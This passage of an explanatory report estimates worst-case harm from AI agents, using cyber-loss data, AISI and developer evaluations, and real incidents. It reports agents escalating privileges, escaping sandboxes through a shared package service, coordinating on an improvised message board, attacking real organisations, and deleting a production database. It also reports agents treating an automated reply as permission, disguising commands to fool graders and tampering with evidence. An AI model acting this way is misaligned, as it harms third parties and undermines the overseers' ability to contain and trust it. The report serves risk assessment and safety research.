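A hundred losses with none above $10 billion would be consistent with any of the three ceilings, but more data could rule out the lowest. If the ceiling were $10 trillion, there would be less than a 1% chance that 500 losses included none above $10 billion. But it would take about 4,400 losses of at least $1 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one above $1 trillion, and Advisen recorded only about 700 losses above $2 million in twelve years. Loss data therefore barely help to choose among the high ceilings, even though choosing a higher one more than triples the average loss.

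How an analyst imposes the ceiling matters much less. The shadow mean is about 1.8 times the average from the sharp cut-off, which makes it $176 million with the $10 billion ceiling. (Taleb and Cirillo's own formula makes the shadow mean the higher of the two here, although they write that a sharp cut-off gives the higher average.) Counting every loss above the ceiling as exactly $10 billion gives an average of about $199 million.

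An insurer can avoid the problem by capping what a contract pays. Dacorogna and colleagues write that when α is 1 or less, reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) offer only limited cover, which makes their own expected loss finite. The harm beyond the limit still happens, but somebody else pays for it. Taleb and Cirillo add that many capped contracts on the same source of risk can together cost the reinsurer far more than any one cap. A fault in an agent that thousands of insured companies use would be one such source.

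### Whether agents would follow the same curve

These losses came from human attackers and ordinary mistakes between 2008 and 2020. A capable agent might keep going until it reaches its objective, whereas a thief may stop once he has the money and a bug doesn't look for another way in. Agents could also do less harm than this record suggests if companies mostly give them minor tasks and little access. Even for conventional cyber losses, Shevchenko and colleagues warn that the pattern keeps changing and that estimates from past losses are backward-looking. They recommend combining the data with scenarios, in which experts describe events that haven't happened yet.

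The data also record money that organisations lost, which is not the same as harm. Taleb and Cirillo note that a firm can't lose much more than it is worth. If the pharmacy were worth $3 million and its agent changed the doses of thousands of patients, the data might show a loss of $3 million, however many patients died.

The record also contains few failures that affected many organisations at once. Advisen has two categories for events too widespread to assign to one victim, and they contain only 12 of the 4,667 losses. Eleven of the 12 are large-scale hacks or identity thefts, which cost $469 million each on average, more than 40 times the overall mean. Neither category appears in Malavasi and colleagues' sample, probably because that sample includes only losses tied to a particular company. Their estimates may therefore miss these shared failures, which would matter most if thousands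 of companies ran copies of one agent.

Losses can have a heavy tail even if there is a ceiling on the harm each agent can do. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with an α of about 1. If every failure destroyed exactly the firm where it happened and harmed nobody else, each loss would be capped at that firm's value, yet the losses taken together would look as though they had no ceiling. Malavasi and colleagues allowed for company size, but only by sorting firms into three broad classes.

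So the record shows no visible ceiling on losses across all these organisations, but a particular deployment could still have one. An insurer that covers thousands of firms has to worry about the combined tail. The pharmacy needs a value of *H* for its own agent, and it can find one only by working out what the agent can reach.

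## What controlled tests show about agents exceeding their access

An engineer could test what the pharmacy's agent can reach by building a copy of the pharmacy's network, putting the agent inside and seeing how far it gets. Researchers have run many tests like this on other networks. Some tell the agent to break in, which measures its capability, while others give it a different job and record whether it breaks in anyway, which measures its inclination. An agent needs both to exceed its access. In Bouke's formula, inclination corresponds to *a*, the chance that an agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and capability affects *b*, the chance that the attempt succeeds.

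### Attacks that the testers requested

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a fictional company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

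If the steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would mean passing each step about 96.3% of the time, and finishing 6 in 10 would mean passing each about 98.4% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the chance of completing the attack. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is better at this range, but it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was not evidence that the industrial controls would have stopped it.

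AISI told the model to attack, started it inside the network, provided no active defenders and set no penalty for triggering alarms. The results are therefore evidence only of capability. AISI concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI later spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of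 its own, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how often the public versions would complete such an attack. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to estimate the worst case, because safeguards make attacks rarer without reducing the harm each one does.

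The absence of defenders is a more serious gap, because a security team that notices an intruder halfway can reduce the size of the harm as well as its probability. Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to act, though perhaps not a small business with no one on duty overnight, such as a pharmacy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

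Tests on simulated targets can understate harm as well as overstate it. AISI turned off some of Windows' protections and used systems without the latest security updates, which probably made the attack easier. But the test ended once the model controlled the research systems, so it couldn't show whether an intruder would have spread to other companies, as NotPetya did.

For the pharmacy, the most useful detail may be a mistake in the range. A specialist security company had helped AISI build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture. Even so, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The models used that access, which weakens the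 result as evidence that they could break in from outside. The mistake also shows how hard it is to list an agent's access correctly, since specialists got it wrong on a small network they had designed themselves.

An agent can also learn more than its operators intended without taking control of anything. In another exercise, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

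Some tests use real products instead of a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the tasks rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So agents can find flaws that testers didn't plant, although breaking into one product is much easier than crossing a defended network undetected.

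### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a research non-profit, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve that can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it, *h* is the model's time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The horizon is in human working time, so it doesn't show how long the model itself takes.

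In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

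To locate *h*, testers need some tasks that the model fails about half the time. If it completes nearly all of them, testers learn only that its horizon is longer than the tests. AISI has this problem with its set of cyber tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

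Even a reliable horizon doesn't cap the length of task an agent can complete. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person four hours and 20% of those that take 64 hours. A longer task also doesn't necessarily do more harm, since deleting a database takes seconds.

The horizon is more useful for judging how soon a sandbox test goes out of date. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for 80% success has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in the year after a test.

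### The skills needed for self-replication

AISI also tests the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself to another computer, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

AISI cautions that success on these simplified tasks doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions. The agent would need all the skills in the same attempt. If it needed four and had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would succeed at all of them only about 13% of the time. A cloud company might also refuse its payment or close its account, and the model's developer might notice the files being transferred out.

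In these tests, the model is told to perform the tasks, so the results don't show whether it would try to replicate unprompted. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But within a year, AISI reported attacks that nobody had requested.

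### Attacks that nobody requested

A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people install, so one attack can affect everyone who uses it. To see whether models would attempt this unasked, AISI gave them a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed accidental. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such behaviour.

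The targets and the internet were simulated, and other language models invented the result of every action, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Success in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a real software project. The test is almost the reverse of Zero Energy, where the model had to overcome working defences but was following orders. Astra's 29.2% and its perfect record on Zero Energy don't together imply that it would break into a real company in 29% of its jobs, because most jobs don't involve hacking and the public version has its safeguards on.

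Clearer instructions made attacks much rarer but didn't eliminate them. In an earlier set of AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. AISI reported 29.2% later that month, so the rate apparently depends heavily on the details of the test.

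Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A permission check outside the agent would have stopped the attack at that point, because nobody had approved it.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. In the table below, the first row shows AISI's result and the rest come from the system card:

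| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted, out-of-scope target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round another model's veto | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
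| Received a serious flag in a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra therefore looks much more likely than Sol to exceed its scope in one test and much less likely in the others. One possible reason is that models often suspect they are being tested. This might make attacks more common in AISI's simulation, because attacking a fake target does no harm, and good behaviour more common in OpenAI's tests, because the model expects to be graded. Apollo Research also tested Astra and found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment.

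Astra's suspicions that it was in a simulation don't show that it would hold back in a real system, because models can mistake real systems for simulated ones. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted out of scope. Unclear instructions can also make an agent seem inclined to disobey. OpenAI points out that in a separate AISI exercise, in which test agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

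The last row of the table is closest to the pharmacy's situation, because its tasks were ordinary. OpenAI had each model redo the final part of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, while another model simulated the results of each action. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. That is about one in 1,600, so a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six flagged runs daily.

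In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. In another, an application blocked it from adding test users, so it added them directly to the underlying database. This is privilege escalation, as it would be if the pharmacy's agent used the courier's password. No one had attacked these agents, and they were only trying to finish their tasks. The harm was simulated and would probably have been small, but the same behaviour could do far more damage if the key opened a payment system.

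### Severe harm from harmless instructions

Agents can do some harm without exceeding their access. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In one example, a user asks the agent to create an account with restricted access. The agent also changes the login settings for the whole computer, which makes every account on it easier to attack. Access controls wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it had permission to change those settings. At the pharmacy, an agent might set up a login for a temporary worker and weaken security for all the pharmacists.

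To find such cases, the researchers started with harmless tasks from an existing benchmark. A language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur in each task and reworded the instruction to make that harm more likely, while keeping the request harmless and realistic. The system then ran the agent, examined what it had done and revised the wording. From 361 starting points, this process led Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave harmfully in up to 72.5% of the cases involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. Many of the successful wordings also led other companies' agents to behave harmfully.

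The researchers were searching for requests that would go wrong, so those percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary request will. If each wording had a 5% chance of causing harm, someone who tried 25 wordings would find at least one harmful result about 72% of the time. A search is still appropriate for estimating the worst case, because a single harmless request that leads to severe harm shows that the harm doesn't require an attacker.

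The study is hard to classify as a test of either capability or inclination. Jones and colleagues count only cases where the agent's reasoning showed that it was deliberately working towards the harmful result, which excludes simple errors such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". But the agents had usually misread what the user wanted and weren't pursuing aims of their own. "Severe" refers to the kind of harm, such as exposing private data or losing access to a system, not its amount.

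### Persuading people who have something to lose

An agent that can't get into the pharmacy's bank account might persuade the finance director to make a payment. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Earlier, in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is one reason to think this route adds little to the agent's reach.

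A donation is better evidence than a changed survey answer because it costs the donor money. But people can give to a cause because they care about it, and may be glad afterwards that somebody asked, so giving is against their interests only in that it leaves them with less money. A finance director who pays a false invoice, by contrast, loses the company's money and perhaps his job, and would have refused if he had known the truth. The preprint is therefore strong evidence against the idea that trained people can match AI at persuasion in general, but it leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction mostly untested.

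A closer test would give participants money to keep, warn them that the other side might be lying, and compare how often an AI system and a skilled human persuaded them to make a choice that lost the money. Even then, someone with $50 at stake may be less careful than a director about to send $2 million, and the director can call a colleague first. Researchers can't ethically test this by tricking people into ruinous losses.

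Such experiments also test only whether the system can persuade people, since the researchers tell it to try. Without better evidence that the director would refuse, the engineer should still list the payments he can make among the things the agent can reach.

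## What happened when agents misused real access

Several agents have misused real credentials and network connections, so the pharmacy's engineer can study actual incidents as well as simulations. For each incident, she would want to know what access people intended the agent to have, what access they actually gave it, what it reached, how much harm it did and what ended the incident.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

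PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's system. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token (a digital key) that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database, along with the backups on the same volume.

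The task required access only to the test copy. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave its holder control of everything in the account. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, though he admits the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens he lists mostly limit where the holder can act, not what it can do there. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the production database, but one created to manage domains in the production environment could presumably still have deleted the volumes there.

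This was privilege escalation, since nobody gave the agent the token, but the agent didn't have to defeat any security control. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but that didn't stop it. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it generated an explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it was generated after the event.

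The agent deleted one volume, but the token gave access to the whole account, so the harm was well below what the token allowed.

### How much data PocketOS got back

Published accounts disagree about the recovery. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

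All of this matches what Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But on 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the message. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". The later accounts are more credible because one comes from Crane, who had lost the data and publicly attacked Railway over it. Only Railway says that every record came back, and no outsider has published a check of that claim. Still, the lasting harm was probably two or three days of disruption and a lot of manual work, not the loss of three months of records.

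Crane couldn't have counted on this. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, but he believed that the only backups were on the deleted volume. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Anyone estimating PocketOS's maximum loss from Railway's statements would have assumed that almost none of the data could be recovered.

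Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. After the incident, it extended the delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and to backups. This is an improvement because it works however the agent behaves, as long as somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane's customers noticed at once because they had people arriving to collect cars. But if an agent deleted a pharmacy's rarely opened archive on a Friday afternoon, the pharmacy might not notice until Monday, after the 48 hours had run out.

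An agent can also get overly broad permissions by inheriting them from a person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting people who had never used the agent.

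### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In the PocketOS case, a person had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. OpenAI's agents had to break through technical controls to reach anyone else's systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models, with some safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that stores packages so that the sandboxes don't have to fetch them from the internet. But all the agents shared Artifactory, and with only the permission to install packages, they could leave messages for one another. The service also had flaws through which the agents could reach the internet.

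In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces this behaviour back to May. An agent in training needed files it couldn't download, and tried unsuccessfully to get online through Artifactory. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 26 June, agents began to take over Artifactory with administrator privileges. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another flaw and got back onto the internet.

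That last step weakens the engineer's argument. OpenAI's security staff had found that their list of what the agents could reach was wrong and corrected it, but the corrected list stayed accurate for only about a day.

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their exercises. They found login credentials that its users had accidentally published, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of connected machines. OpenAI says the agents accessed "limited internal data" and that its own customers' data was unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face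 breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other third parties' systems.

### Why the agents did it, and how they worked together

OpenAI invited three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because the designers had unintentionally made their exercise impossible. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The attack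 seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked. Their belief was wrong, and they could apparently have submitted their answers without attacking anyone.

Bouke uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how strongly impossible tasks were associated with the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about

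$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. This ratio compares exercises, not attempts, so it doesn't mean that an agent with an impossible task was 47 times as likely to attack.

The message board can also make long attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any one of them. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes all five is about one in 14 million. If they share what they find, only one agent has to work out each step, and the chance that the group completes all five is more than 99%. These figures are invented and assume independent attempts, and Bouke treats the idea that sharing acts like a larger number of attempts as a hypothesis that needs testing. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none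 could have reached alone. For example, one agent published 14 working credentials on the board, which others could then use. Even a thorough test of a single agent could miss what a group can do by sharing.

Several things limited what the investigators could establish. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the warnings in May. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the text discloses any redaction important to their conclusions. Because they had so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. This was meant to fool the scoring program, but it would also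 hamper an investigator.

No one at OpenAI stopped the attack. Activity peaked on 11 July and fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and acted to contain it the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen credentials revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

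### Tests that were connected to the real world

Other agents attacked real organisations because somebody had connected a test to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. Bouke lists an open internet connection and a misconfiguration as causes in all three cases, and adds a simulated target that could be confused with a real one for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

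The internal model stopped its attack when it identified the computer it had broken into as unrelated to its exercise, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 continued theirs. Google's Gemini made three intrusions in a similar evaluation and stopped each time after identifying the target as real.

AISI also found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 runs, but fewer than 19 runs may have been involved, since one run may contain several actions. Poor instructions may again explain part of the behaviour, since in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no solution existed.

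The open internet connection in these tests was part of the agents' access, even though nobody meant to grant it. The agents exceeded their access only when they broke into other people's computers. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, agents had to exploit a flaw just to reach the internet. An accurate list of connections would have revealed the danger in Anthropic's tests, but might not have in OpenAI's, because the flaw was previously unknown.

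In the least certain case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026, during an evaluation. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it on 24 September. Bouke read OpenAI's account and couldn't determine whether the task was possible within the agent's permitted scope, whether the agent stopped by itself, or whether other agents were involved. Bouke also doesn't report that the agent reached patients' records or the system that pays claims, and access to a statistics portal doesn't necessarily give access to either. It is reasonable to count this as an agent exceeding its scope, but not as evidence that an agent compromised a national health system.

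### Why collections of incidents don't give rates of risk

A few well-documented cases can't show how often such incidents happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses made public between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm to a real person or organisation.

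The 24% figure depends mostly on what people choose to publish, so it isn't the chance that an agent will cause harm. Calculating that chance would mean dividing the harmful runs by all runs, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Across the full catalogue, 285 records are research demonstrations or weaknesses reported to the company responsible, and only five of these involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks and accidents observed in use, and 179 of them involved real harm. If security researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen from 24% to 15% without any agent becoming safer. Removing the records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the share from 24% to 40%.

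The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. This gap may be evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but the two groups also contain different kinds of records. More than half of the records about fully autonomous systems describe attacks or accidents in use, while almost all of those about assistants describe demonstrations and reported weaknesses. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants.

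Bouke's smaller, stricter collection covers 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026, nearly all of them in tests or training. The agent had an effect outside its permitted scope in 20 of the 22, and Bouke lists an open internet connection as a cause in 19. The 19 include the Hugging Face attack, so the figure doesn't separate connections that people left open from those that agents forced open. Companies seldom report attempts that their defences blocked, so the 20 out of 22 doesn't measure how often agents' attempts succeed. PocketOS is missing from the list, perhaps because Bouke generally required a report from the AI developer, an evaluator or a public authority.

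Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents, all of which involved an actual failure or harm because they excluded any that didn't. They also checked a sample of the records that their search had passed over, and 8.2% of these belonged in the collection. If the sample was typical, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the true total. More usefully, they identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents breaks down, and all 12 occurred both when a person was involved at every step and when the agent worked largely on its own. More autonomy changed the form of the failures, especially whether anybody could see, stop or undo them. They attribute this to how people deploy an agent as well as to the model.

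Even a complete collection would help the pharmacy's engineer only if it recorded the right details. The registry has no information on the agent's level of tool access for any of its 487 records, so she can't use it to check whether harm usually stays within granted access. It also has too little on financial losses and on whether people could reverse the harm. Evaluations have a similar gap. Bouke reviewed 102 of them, and only 11 clearly recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones. In the rest, a low rate of harm might mean that the agents rarely attempted harm or that the barriers worked.

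### What kept the known harm small

| Case | Access intended | Access granted | Access reached | Known harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A test copy | Files that included an account-wide token | Production database and its backups | Two or three days of disruption | Railway restored the data |
| Hugging Face | A sandbox and software packages | A shared service with unknown flaws | 41 production servers, credentials and private code | Exposure of code and limited internal data | Many runs ended; Hugging Face revoked credentials |
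| Anthropic's evaluations | Simulated targets | An open internet connection | Three real organisations | Intrusions; a malicious package on 15 systems | One model stopped itself |
| AISI's tests | A cybersecurity exercise | An open internet connection | Real people and organisations | Not established | Not established |
| Australian portal | An evaluation | An open connection and weak permissions | A government statistics portal | Not established | Not established |

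Agents have exceeded the access they were given, and in the Hugging Face case they got past controls that a leading AI company had just repaired. But the known harm was far smaller than in the worst software failures. Nobody is known to have died, and none of these cases cost nearly as much as CrowdStrike's faulty update.

System design limited some of the harm. The agent's token couldn't reach Railway's off-site copies, so a loss that looked permanent turned out to be temporary. But Railway had built those copies for fires and broken disks, and its customer didn't know they would help. OpenAI's sandbox did not contain the agents. Their runs ended, which probably reduced the harm, but a run that ends for an unrelated reason is poor containment. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but it is the company's own assessment, and the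 monitoring wouldn't help a customer whose agent comes from elsewhere.

People responded well to the damage at PocketOS but slowly in almost every other case. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to notice suspicious activity, and almost eight weeks to notice the agent on the Australian portal. Because detection can take that long, any list of known harms is probably incomplete.

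Letting agents give up might make it easier to limit harm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried seven more times before the incident ended. Bouke also cites a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 54% of one set of tasks, but in only 9% when it could ask for a human to step in. Giving agents a way out reduces how often they look for a workaround, but not how much damage they could do if they found one.

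The harm at Hugging Face seems to have been small mainly because of the agents' aims. They were looking for information about a scoring program, and destroying things wouldn't have helped them get it. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents had administrator control of a group of production machines and could presumably have deleted or altered much of what those machines held, so the small amount of harm doesn't show the limit of what they could have done.

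A harmless aim also offers limited protection. The PocketOS agent was only trying to fix a mismatched credential, but the method it chose deleted a company's database. The agents at Hugging Face were already researching ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and they would have had a reason to wipe a server if they had believed that doing so would clear the evidence of their cheating.

Some agents held back for other reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the online version of the investigators' report, describes one agent that refused to join the attack after concluding that another agent's datasets were malicious. But about 700 took part, many after recognising that the attack was outside their task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate,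 among other things, whether agents in incidents like this would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

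## How experts, insurers and developers judge the worst case

Loss records and incident reports include only failures that have already happened. To judge how bad future failures could get, researchers survey experts, insurers decide what they would cover, and AI companies and legislators choose how much harm should trigger special precautions.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some joined by invitation or through a colleague, and others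 nominated themselves on a public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
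|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
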